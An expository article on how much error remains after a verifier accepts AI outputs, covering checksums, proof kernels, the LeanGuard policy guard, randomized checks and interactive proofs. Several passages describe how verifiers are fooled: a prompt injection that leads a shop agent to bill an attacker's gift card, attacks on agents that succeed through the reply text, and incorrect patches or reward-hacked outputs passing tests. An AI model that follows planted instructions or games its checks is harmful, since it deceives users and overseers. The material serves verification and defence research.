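# Residual error bounds for exact and probabilistic verifiers of AI outputs

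## What a verifier does and what error remains after it accepts

A verifier, or checker, is a procedure that accepts or rejects an output of an AI system, called the generator. For example, a language model writes a program and a test suite runs it, or the model writes a proof and a proof checker checks each step. Accepted outputs go to a user, a codebase or a training run. Rejected outputs are discarded or returned to the generator for another attempt.

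Some verifiers accept an output only when it provably has the required property, so no undetected error remains to be estimated. With most verifiers, acceptance is only evidence that the output is correct, and some wrong outputs get through. Anyone who relies on the accepted outputs then needs a residual error bound, which is an upper limit, either proved or stated with a confidence level, on the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

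*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the verifiers that supply the reward when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For code, a harness runs the program against unit tests. Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, checks proofs, and scripts grade the tool calls of agents that act through other software. Where no simple rule captures what a good answer is, a second language model judges the first model's answer. The survey reports errors in all of these. Errors occur even with Lean, because a valid proof may prove a formal statement that doesn't express the intended problem. Safety filters also accept or reject text, and for them a wrong output is a harmful one.

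### Two error rates, and two meanings of "false positive"

An output is either correct or wrong, and the verifier either accepts or rejects it, which makes four possible outcomes, two of them mistakes. The false accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. The false reject rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Residual error is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. It is easy to confuse with the false accept rate, but its denominator is all accepted outputs rather than all wrong outputs.

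Most papers use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but these terms can have opposite meanings in different papers. For Gupta and Joshi, a false positive is a wrong response that the verifier rewards, so their false positive rate is the false accept rate. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a language model as a judge to certify that another model's failure rate is below a threshold. A positive verdict in their notation means that the judge flags the response, so their false positive rate is the probability of flagging a reliable response, which is the false reject rate. The false accept rate appears only as one minus their true positive rate.

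Both conventions are valid, because "positive" means whatever the check looks for. A check that screens for harm naturally counts a flag as the positive. A "false positive rate of 2%" may therefore mean that the check accepts 2% of the bad outputs or that it rejects 2% of the good ones, and readers can tell which only from the paper's own definition.

### From error rates to residual error

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong before any checking, b the false accept rate and a the false reject rate. The four outcomes then make up these shares of all outputs:

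| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | pb | p(1 − b) |
| Correct output | (1 − p)(1 − a) | (1 − p)a |

Residual error is the wrong part of the "accepts" column divided by the whole column:

residual error = pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs, 10% of them wrong, and a verifier accepts 5% of wrong outputs (b = 5%) and rejects 2% of correct ones (a = 2%). The verifier accepts 50 of the 1,000 wrong outputs and 8,820 of the 9,000 correct ones, so 50 of the 8,870 accepted outputs are wrong, a residual error of about 0.56%. In the next table, the verifier stays the same and only the generator changes.

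| Wrong before checking (p) | Wrong and accepted, per 10,000 | Correct and accepted, per 10,000 | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 9,702 | 0.05% |
| 10% | 50 | 8,820 | 0.56% |
| 50% | 250 | 4,900 | 4.9% |
| 90% | 450 | 980 | 31% |

The residual error therefore depends on the error rate before checking as well as on the verifier's own error rates. A user told only that a checker "misses 5% of errors" cannot work out how often its accepted outputs are wrong. The odds that an accepted output is wrong equal the odds before checking, p/(1 − p), multiplied by b/(1 − a). Here that factor is about one twentieth, so the verifier cuts the odds of error roughly twentyfold, and whether the result is tolerable depends on the starting odds.

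The exception is an exact verifier, one that is sound for every possible input. Its b is 0, so the numerator and the residual error are both zero for any p, even if the generator is wrong 99% of the time. It may still reject many correct outputs, which wastes work but lets no error through. When b is above zero, false rejects increase the residual error somewhat, because they leave fewer correct outputs among the accepted ones. In the first example, raising a from 2% to 40% increases the residual error from 0.56% to 0.92%.

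Real verifiers can differ much more than this. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a language model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. If these figures are rates as the survey defines them, the model verifier leaves a residual error of 4.3% when a tenth of the answers are wrong, and 29% when half are. The rule-based checker leaves no residual error in either case on that sample.

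Users seldom know p, but they can often calculate it from the share of all outputs that the verifier rejects, which is a + (1 − a − b)p. Feng and colleagues use the same relation to convert a tolerated failure rate into the flag rate that an imperfect judge should show. In the first example, the verifier rejects 11.3% of outputs, so p = (11.3% − 2%) / 93% = 10%. The calculation holds only if a and b are right for the outputs being checked. Estimates of both have sampling error, which confidence limits have to account for.

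Retrying until the verifier accepts can raise the residual error when some tasks are harder than others. If attempts at a given task are independent and equally likely to be wrong, the formula gives the residual error for that task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 10% of attempts wrong, and half are hard, with 90% wrong. With the same verifier, one attempt at each task leaves a residual error of 4.9%, as in the table, because half of all attempts are wrong. Retrying until every task has an accepted output leaves 0.56% on the easy tasks and 31% on the hard ones, an average of 16%. The error is higher with retries because the verifier rejects most first attempts at the hard tasks, and retrying continues until those tasks also have accepted outputs.

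### Average rates and worst-case limits

A false accept rate is measured over the wrong outputs of a particular source, so "b = 5%" means that the verifier accepts 5% of those outputs. A worst-case limit is a stronger claim because it bounds the probability of acceptance for every wrong output. If the verifier makes no random choices, that probability is either 0 or 1 for each output, so one wrong output that it would accept puts the worst case at 1, however rare that output is. A bounded-error check makes random choices of its own, which allows a useful limit between 0 and 1. Gupta and Joshi mention an answer checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. A test set whose correct answers are all below 10,000 would not reveal this fault.

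Engineers drew this distinction long before language models, and the term "undetected error" comes from them. A sender computes a few check bits from a message and appends them. The receiver recomputes the bits and discards the message if they do not match. Corruption goes undetected when it turns one valid combination of message and check bits into another, and coding theorists call the chance of this the probability of undetected error.

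*Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015) compared error-detecting codes for the US Federal Aviation Administration. If corruption scrambles the data completely at random, a k-bit check accepts the result with probability 1/2^k, whichever code is used. For 32 bits that is about one in 4.3 billion. But noise on a good channel tends to flip only a bit or two, and a 32-bit checksum that adds up the message in 32-bit blocks misses about 1.5% of two-bit errors, more than sixty million times its rate for random corruption. Two flips cancel if they fall in the same column of the sum (roughly 1 chance in 32) and go in opposite directions (1 in 2), which gives a probability of roughly 1/64, or 1.6%.

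A code also guarantees that it will catch every corruption that flips fewer bits than its Hamming distance, the smallest number of flipped bits it can miss, wherever the flips fall. It is easy to mistake an average for such a guarantee. Engineers had generally assumed that 2 to the power of minus the number of check bits, the figure for purely random corruption, was also an upper limit on undetected error for channels that flip each bit independently. Leung-yan-cheong and Hellman (1976), in *Concerning a bound on undetected error probability*, showed that Hamming codes obey this limit and gave examples of other codes that exceed it.

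"Residual error" is the corresponding term in safety engineering. IEC 61784-3 (*Industrial communication networks*, 2021), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety messages on factory networks, relates a total residual error rate to safety integrity levels, the four grades of how dependable a safety function must be. A 2022 article that Felix Wieczorek co-wrote equates the residual error probability with the probability of undetected errors.

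The OPC Foundation's *Constraints on the calculation of system characteristics*, part of a specification for industrial communication that follows the IEC standard, calculates a rate of undetected errors. It multiplies the rate of communication errors by a "conditional residual error probability", the chance that the check misses an error that has occurred. Despite its name, this second factor corresponds to b above, and the product to pb. The specification uses a 32-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which computes the check bits by a form of polynomial division. Numerical evaluation over all relevant data lengths, and over bit error probabilities up to one half, gave a conditional probability of at most 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. At ten communication errors an hour, that allows at most four undetected errors in a billion hours.

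The designers also built in a way to enforce their assumption of ten errors an hour. According to the OPC Foundation's *PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link* (PFH and PFD are measures of dangerous failure), a receiver that detects two errors too close together switches to fail-safe values until an operator acknowledges the fault. Limiting the detected errors indirectly limits the undetected ones. In the terms used above, the system keeps p low by monitoring how often the verifier rejects.

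All these limits concern random faults. IEC states that its standard does not cover security. *The CRC-32 Checksum (crc32)*, a page from Connected: Internet Encyclopedia that reproduces part of the internet specification RFC 1510, describes the checksum as "neither keyed nor collision-proof". The computation uses no secret, so anyone who alters an unprotected message can also recompute the check bits to match. The one-in-4.3-billion figure therefore does not apply to deliberate changes.

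Errors in AI outputs fall between random noise and deliberate attack. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks, in which an automated attacker searched for a known-incorrect patch that the tests would accept. It found one on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could iterate. Training that rewards acceptance performs a similar search, so this matters even when nobody intends an attack.

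Testing alone also cannot establish a worst-case limit. Koopman and colleagues simulated nearly a trillion three-bit corruptions of 4,064-bit messages under one aviation checksum and found 1,064 that it missed. When they ran a slightly larger simulation with messages 32 bits shorter, they found none. They thought the checksum probably catches every three-bit error at the shorter length, but they did not consider this proven, because there could be undetected errors that the simulation never tried. Whether a CRC detects an error does not depend on the data in the message, so for CRCs they could check every possible pattern of a given number of flipped bits instead of sampling, and get exact figures.

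## When an exact verifier leaves no error to bound

To call a real checker exact is to rely on four premises:

1. The verifier examines the very output that goes into use, not a summary or a translation of it.
2. Its procedure is sound for every possible output, so it accepts nothing that violates the specification.
3. The running program carries out that procedure.
4. The specification states what the user needs.

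Suppose premises 1 to 3 hold and the verifier accepts an output. Then the program followed the procedure, the procedure accepts only what meets the specification, and the output the program examined is the one that goes into use. So the output in use meets the specification. This argument doesn't depend on where the output came from, so the false accept rate is zero for any generator, even an attacker who has spent a year looking for a bad output the verifier would accept, and there is no residual error to bound.

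Concluding that an output is right, and not only that it meets the specification, also requires premise 4. This premise can fail while the other three hold, for instance when a proof is valid but the theorem was mistranslated. Premise 3 fails if the checker has a bug that matters. Doubts about an exact verifier are therefore doubts about a premise, and engineers reduce them by reviewing the specification and keeping the program that must be correct as small as possible.

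### Small kernels and untrusted provers

Proof checking is the clearest case of exact verification. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. One rule allows the conclusion B once the list contains both A and "A implies B". To check that step, a program only has to find those two statements earlier in the list. If the axioms are true and the rules derive only true statements from true statements, every line of a proof that passes is true, including the last one, which is the theorem.

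Finding a proof is much harder than checking it. A language model may try thousands of wrong steps first, and the software around it may be full of bugs. Neither affects the verdict, because a small program called the kernel compares each step with the rules and rejects any that break them. Only the kernel and whatever it runs on have to be correct.

Proof assistants, the programs in which people write formal proofs, achieve this separation in two main ways. The de Bruijn criterion, named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, requires a proof assistant to output complete proofs that a small independent program can check. Anyone who distrusts the assistant can then write their own checker. The LCF design, which Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, does not need to store the proof. It makes "theorem" a data type, and the programming language ensures that other code can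 create values of that type only by calling the kernel's functions, one for each rule. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof, so people need to understand those lines rather than the proof.

The same idea works outside logic. Computer scientists use the term "certificate" for extra evidence that makes an answer easy to check. Suppose an untrusted program reports that 8051 = 83 × 97. Finding these factors by trial division would mean trying the 23 primes from 2 to 83, but checking the report takes one multiplication.

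That multiplication proves that 83 and 97 are factors of 8051, but not that they are prime. A checker that only multiplies would also accept 1 × 8051. Its false accept rate is zero for the property "these two numbers multiply to 8051", but the user wanted prime factors, so premise 4 fails. Every composite number below 121 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so the checker can prove that both factors are prime with eight more divisions, which show that none of these divides 83 or 97.

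### LeanGuard: an exact check on an agent's actions

Exact verifiers can also check outputs that aren't mathematical. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanGuard, a program that compares each tool call a language model agent proposes, such as a refund or an exchange, with a policy written in Lean. The program runs the call only if the policy allows it.

In one LeanGuard example, a shop's agent reads a tool output into which an attacker has inserted an instruction to bill a price difference to the attacker's gift card. An unguarded agent follows the instruction. LeanGuard takes its evidence from the shop's database and its own log of earlier events, never from text inside a tool output. It finds no confirmation from the customer and no such card on the account, so it denies the call.

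A policy consists of permits, requirements and forbids, and the decision rule is:

allow = at least one permit holds, and every applicable requirement holds, and no applicable forbid holds, and no relevant rule failed to evaluate

Because of the last condition, missing or malformed data leads to a denial. Rules can also refer to past actions. A policy can require the agent to look up an order before changing it, or to change an order at most once.

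Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of a policy in two ways, as an executable program and in LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic (the logic of "before", "since" and "once"). They proved that, for every policy and every history, the program allows a call only if the logical definition does. Lean checks these proofs once, when someone builds the policy. LeanGuard therefore needs no new proof for each call, unlike a proof checker, which receives a new proof with every output.

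The theorem assumes that the software reading the database reports its contents accurately, that every call with consequences passes through LeanGuard, and that people have specified the policy correctly. For τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, the policies came to 45 rules in 583 lines. An AI tool drafted them, and people reviewed and corrected them.

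Five models from the Qwen family attempted 278 of these tasks each. Without a guard, they made at least 33 calls that changed the database in violation of the policy, in 28 of 1,390 episodes (2.0%). With LeanGuard, 0.0% of episodes had such violations. Sankar and colleagues point out that this result holds by construction because only allowed calls run. It is therefore not a measured error rate, and a larger experiment would not make it more certain. Two other guardrails, ToolSafe and Progent, left violations in 1.6% and 2.6% of episodes. Neither result differs significantly from having no guard, but violations were judged against LeanGuard's own policy, which puts any other system at a disadvantage.

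The remaining failures lie outside the theorem, and the four premises help locate them. LeanGuard examines tool calls but not the text the agent sends to the customer, so premise 1 does not hold for that text. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, attacks that work through the reply alone succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the guard and 41.0% without it. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that succeeded despite it.

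For consent, the theorem proves only that a matching, unused confirmation is on record. The proof doesn't cover how a conversation becomes that record. In the τ²-bench experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and Sankar and colleagues found that it got some approvals wrong, including one kind that dropped the customer's payment limit. The claim that the customer agreed to the action therefore has an error to bound in these experiments, even though the claim that a confirmation is on record does not.

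### What exactness costs

Some exact verifiers reject many correct outputs. On DTap, LeanGuard cut success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of that loss comes from the deployment, which gave agents permission to read but not to write. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely require writing, success stayed at about 75%. On τ²-bench, task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LeanGuard showed the agent which rule it had broken, a difference that could be due to chance. When LeanGuard reported only that the call had not run, success fell to 68.9%, which was statistically significant.

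Other refusals result more directly from soundness. LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls on DTap because it could not determine what they would do, and 2,728 of these were general shell commands. Many of the calls may have been harmless, but a sound checker has to refuse whatever it cannot analyse.

A sound program checker that always returns a verdict must reject some correct programs, because Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour meets a given non-trivial specification. Requiring the generator to supply a proof with each program makes checking easy, but the checker still rejects correct programs that arrive without a proof.

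In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study verifiers that check a model's reasoning step by step. They argue that wrongly rejecting a step often does little harm because the generator can try again. Wrongly accepting one is worse, since later steps build on it. Suppose a generator gets each step right half the time and a task takes 20 steps. Without checking, it completes the task correctly about once in a million attempts. With a verifier that judges every step correctly, it needs an average of two tries per step, or about 40 in all. Wrong rejections would increase the number of tries but would not put a wrong step into the result.

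Many tasks, such as writing a persuasive essay or a fair summary, have no precise specification to check outputs against. One alternative is to learn a verifier from an expert's judgements. Balcan and colleagues calculated what must be given up to ensure that such a verifier never accepts a wrong step, even while it is still learning.

In this setting, the learner starts with a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which always agrees with the expert. It sees a piece of reasoning, predicts the first faulty step (or accepts the whole), and then learns the expert's answer. The learner makes a soundness mistake if it accepts a faulty step by picking a later one, and a completeness mistake if it rejects a correct step by picking one too early in the reasoning.

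A learner that may make both kinds of mistake can follow the majority of the candidates in H that still fit the evidence. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those candidates, so the learner makes O(log |H|) mistakes, at most 10 for 1,024 candidates. A learner that must never make a soundness mistake can accept a step only when all the remaining candidates accept it. For some sets H, no such learner can guarantee fewer than |H| − 1 mistakes, which is 1,023 for 1,024 candidates.

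A simple set of candidates shows where the gap comes from. Suppose each of the 1,024 candidates rejects one step, different for each candidate, and accepts everything else. Whenever a new step appears, the cautious learner has to reject it, since the candidate that rejects it might be the right one. If the expert then approves the step, the learner rules out only that candidate, so this can happen 1,023 times. A learner allowed one soundness mistake can accept everything until the expert rejects a step. That rejection identifies the right candidate, so the learner makes one mistake in total.

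This set is unusually favourable to the tolerant learner, but Balcan and colleagues show that allowing k soundness mistakes reduces the worst-case number of mistakes for any finite set to the order of |H|^(1/(k+1)). For 1,024 candidates and k = 1, their inequality gives at most 44 mistakes of both kinds together. These are worst cases, and some sets can be learned soundly with far fewer mistakes. Still, even the learner that makes no soundness mistakes assumes that some candidate in H agrees with the expert on everything, which would be very hard to establish for a set of neural networks.

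### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend these guarantees from proofs and programs to AI systems that act in the world. They argue that testing cannot justify high confidence, because testers may miss serious failures and attackers may be better at finding them. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

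Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and be conservative where possible.

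The guarantee can be a proof that nothing will go wrong, a proved upper limit on the probability of failure, or a guarantee that an estimate converges on the truth as computation increases. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Automated attack tools are at levels 4 and 5. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time, and level 9 gives a sound upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. They consider level 8 or higher necessary for strong guarantees. Only a proof that the probability of failure is zero removes the need for an error bound, since the other guarantees on the scale are bounds or methods that approach one.

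A proof of zero error holds only within the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. A residual error bound is therefore still needed, and it depends on ε, which somebody has to estimate.

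In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather list the threats directly and ask why each would or would not be a problem. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software testing library, and stresses that these are his personal views.

Dalrymple and colleagues had answered a similar objection by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They added that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The first argument is sound, but it defends the usefulness of world models, not the strength of the guarantee. The second is weaker, because a model can be accurate enough for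 a machine to act on even if people cannot audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues conceded much of this about human behaviour, and proposed modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety under all of them. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but the larger the set, the more safe plans the verifier has to refuse.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks are far too large to verify. Even a small one has billions of parameters, and a proof that treats its floating-point numbers as exact real numbers is not reliable for the network that actually runs. This is a strong objection to proving things about a network, but a much weaker one to checking its output. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to examine only the output, in which case the network can remain a black box. Proof kernels and LeanGuard already work this way.

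The specification is the harder problem. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but respond that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They add that AI could help write and criticise such statements.

In DNA synthesis, whether an exact check is feasible depends on how the safety requirement is worded. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds criticises this proposal because he thinks it would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper that Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, includes a narrower goal among its near-term tasks, which is to build machines that provably cannot make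 certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, an exact check looks feasible with ordinary computing, but it would not protect against a pathogen missing from the list.

The last dispute is about how much work verification requires and how well verified software can perform. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doubts that such software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so the risks of those tasks would remain. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems confined to a theorem prover to take over much of the labour of verification, and developers to reuse specifications and tools from one system to the next. Both sides recommend combining several methods. The 2024 paper also argues that partial successes, such as verified sensors and remote shutdown switches, would be useful even if its most ambitious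 plans fail.

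## How to tell exact, bounded-error and model-based checks apart

A check that gives the same verdict each time it sees the same output can still accept wrong outputs, and a check that makes random choices can be almost impossible to fool. People often trust deterministic checks more than probabilistic ones, which confuses whether the verdict is repeatable with whether acceptance implies that the output has the required property.

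Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives an example of a check that is repeatable but unsound. A program should return the item at position i of the list (alpha, beta, gamma), counting from 0, or a default value if the list has no such position. The input i can be any whole number from −3 to 4. One attempted repair guards only against values of i that are too large. A test suite that tries 0, 2, 3 and 4 accepts this repair on every run, yet for i = −1 the program returns gamma instead of the default. A suite that tries all eight inputs rejects it. This longer suite is an exact verifier for this specification because it leaves no input untested.

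The table gives the answers to both questions for five kinds of check. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so the same prompt should produce the same verdict.

| Check | Same verdict every time? | What acceptance implies |
|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | Yes | The statement follows from the axioms |
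| Test suite | Yes, if the tested program is itself repeatable | The program passed these tests |
| Language model judge at temperature zero | It should | The model approved the output |
| Randomised matrix check | Not always, if the product is wrong | A wrong product had at most a small, known chance of acceptance |
| Language model judge with random sampling | No | The model approved the output this time |

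The judge at temperature zero resembles the four-input test suite. If it accepts a particular wrong output once, it will accept it again, and its error rate can only be bounded using statistics on labelled examples. The matrix check is less repeatable, but its acceptance is much stronger evidence that an output is correct.

### Freivalds' matrix check

Suppose an untrusted program receives two n × n matrices A and B and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. Multiplying A and B by the usual method to check this takes about n³ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds described a faster check in 1979. It picks a random vector v, computes Bv and then A(Bv), and compares the result with Cv. This takes about 3n² multiplications. The check never rejects a correct product, because if AB = C, then A(Bv) = Cv for every v.

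Lu uses the version in which every entry is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, which mathematicians call arithmetic over the two-element field. A short argument limits the chance that a wrong product passes:

1. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a 1 somewhere, say in row i and column j.
2. The check accepts only if Dv is zero in every row, so row i of D multiplied by v must give 0.
3. Fix every entry of v except the jth. These entries contribute a total of 0 or 1 to the result for row i. The jth entry then adds 0 or 1, and exactly one of the two choices brings the result to 0.
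4. The jth entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so row i gives 0 with probability 1/2. The check therefore accepts with probability at most 1/2.

For example, let A have the rows (1 1) and (0 1), and B the rows (1 0) and (1 1). Their product modulo 2 has the rows (0 1) and (1 1). Suppose the program instead returns C, with the rows (0 1) and (1 0), so the last entry is wrong. For v = (1, 1), A(Bv) is (1, 0) but Cv is (1, 1), so the check rejects. For v = (1, 0), both are (0, 1), so it accepts. The check misses this error for two of the four possible vectors, which is exactly the limit of 1/2.

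The argument doesn't depend on where the errors are or how the program produced C, so the limit holds for every wrong product. Each additional independent vector halves it. Two vectors give at most 1/4, the figure Lu quotes, and 20 give at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 vectors take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for recomputing the product.

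The limit of 1/2 on the probability of missing an error covers the hardest cases, such as a single wrong entry. Many wrong products are easier to catch. If D has r linearly independent rows, a single vector misses the error with probability 2⁻ʳ, so a C that is wrong in many unrelated places almost never passes. A trial on randomly scrambled matrices would therefore make the check look better than its guarantee.

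The guarantee requires vectors that are random, independent and unknown to whoever supplies C, so the source of random numbers is part of the trusted base. A generator that knew the vectors could construct a wrong C that agrees with AB on all of them. Reusing one stored set of 20 vectors would make the check repeatable, but some wrong products would then pass every time, and a generator that kept trying might find one.

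### Miller–Rabin and the size of the remaining error

The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a large odd number n is prime. It halves n − 1 until an odd number d remains. It then picks a random base a between 1 and n − 1, computes the remainder of a^d after division by n, and repeatedly squares this remainder modulo n, up to one time fewer than it halved n − 1. If n is prime, the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite. For example, if n = 15, then n − 1 = 2 × 7 and d = 7. With base 2, 2⁷ = 128 leaves the remainder 8, which is neither 1 nor 14, so 15 is composite.

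An odd composite number passes the Miller–Rabin primality test for at most a quarter of the bases, so it passes with k independent random bases with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. Ten bases give the same limit as 20 vectors in Freivalds' check, about one in a million.

This limits the false accept rate, but the residual error also depends on how many of the candidates are composite. Only about one in 355 random odd 1,024-bit numbers is prime, so the odds that a candidate is composite start at 354 to 1. Passing the test with ten bases reduces those odds to at most about one in 3,000, and passing with 20 bases reduces them to about one in three billion. A poor generator is therefore not a serious problem for a bounded-error check, because whoever runs the check can choose enough repetitions to make the residual error negligible, and the computation grows only in proportion to their number.

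Repeated submissions require the same adjustment. If a generator submits a thousand wrong products to a Freivalds check with 20 vectors, the chance that at least one passes is at most about one in a thousand. Using ten more vectors per check brings that bound back to about one in a million.

### Why a judge's repeated votes earn no such limit

It is tempting to treat a language model judge in the same way, by asking it 20 times and counting the votes. Lu sets out what such repetition requires of a check that can err in both directions:

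- Independence: each run examines the same output with fresh randomness.
- A gap: for every possible input, the check accepts with probability at most 1/3 or at least 2/3, never in between.
- Soundness: the inputs with a high acceptance probability are correct.

If all three conditions hold, the majority verdict of an odd number N of runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). With 249 runs, this bound is below one in a million.

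If a judge approves a particular wrong answer on 90% of calls, the gap condition holds for that answer, but soundness fails. A majority vote over three calls approves the answer 97.2% of the time, and a majority vote over nine calls does so 99.9% of the time, so voting makes the mistake more likely. If the judge approves the answer on exactly half of its calls, the gap condition fails, and the majority vote still has a 50% chance of approving it, however many calls there are.

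Independence is the easiest condition to meet with a single model, since fresh samples from the same prompt are independent draws. But the votes only measure how often this model approves this output, which may have little to do with whether the output is correct. At temperature zero, further calls add no information. Votes from different models are not independent, because models often make the same mistakes.

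Proving a gap and soundness for a judge would require an argument that covers every possible output, as Freivalds' argument covers every wrong matrix. Lu points out that good average calibration proves neither condition. Letting the judge abstain when its confidence is low removes doubtful cases, but not the wrong answers it approves with high confidence. Voting can still be worthwhile because it removes some random variation from the verdicts, but the remaining error has to be measured.

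The chance of accepting a wrong output also depends on the rule for combining verdicts from repeated runs. Lu considers a check that accepts a certain wrong output with probability 1/4. The majority of three independent runs accepts it with probability 5/32, or about 16%. If one acceptance out of three is enough, the probability is 37/64, or about 58%. An agent that resubmits a rejected output until the judge approves it is using the rule that one acceptance is enough.

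### Interactive proofs

Bounded-error methods can also check claims that have no known short certificate. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power asks a prover random questions. If the claim is false, the prover cannot answer them reliably.

A standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Suppose the prover claims that no relabelling of the points turns one graph into another. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, relabels its points at random and asks which graph it came from. If the claim is true, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If the claim is false, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing right in all of 23 independent rounds is 2⁻²³, or about one in 8.4 million.

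In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built Merlin-Bench, a benchmark in which language model agents act as the prover. They state that the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, called the soundness error, is at most 2⁻²³ in its protocols. The probability that the verifier rejects a true claim from a sufficiently capable prover is at most 10⁻¹⁰. Neither limit requires trust in the agent, and the soundness limit holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

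Agents often failed to meet this standard. Of the benchmark's 100 cases, 40 require a conversation over several rounds. Averaged over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 21.0 of those 40 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 9.3. Because the generator builds each case so that the claim is true, these scores measure how often agents prove true claims. They do not test the soundness limit, which rests on a mathematical argument.

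In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a human reviewer verifies a language model's claim by requesting details and checking them. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever strategy the model uses. They assume limits, in every round, on how often a check can pass a false claim and how often the reviewer carries out a check wrongly.

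For some tasks, the first limit follows from the task's structure. One of their examples is the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks at least one, a requirement picked at random exposes the conflict with probability at least 1/100. This limit is proved but weak. Reducing the chance of accepting a false claim to 1% would take 459 random checks, whereas checking each requirement once would take 100 and leave no error if the reviewer makes no mistakes. Random checks are more useful when a false claim must break many requirements. If it must break at least 20 of the 100, 21 random checks are enough to reach the same 1%.

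The limit on the reviewer's mistakes is harder to justify, and more checks also make it more likely that a true claim is rejected. If each round of an honest review goes well with probability 99%, a true claim survives 21 rounds only about 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure only in simulations in which a second language model replaced the reviewer, so the experiments do not estimate human error. Answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Their theorem would cover a model as the checker only if someone proved a limit on its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the prover used, and language model judges have no such proof.

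### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Many checks involve neither a trained model nor a proof of soundness. These partial checks are easy to mistake for exact ones because they follow fixed rules and usually give the same verdict when rerun on the same input.

A test suite is the most common example. HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, with an average of 9.6 tests each. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised that average to 764. They asked ChatGPT for difficult inputs, altered these to produce many more, and compared each program's results with a reference solution's. Across 26 language models, scores fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had per task.

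In one case, ChatGPT had to write a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Its program sorted the common elements and then converted them to a set, a data type that does not preserve order. The program passed the original tests because the results happened to come out in the right order, but one of the new inputs exposed the error.

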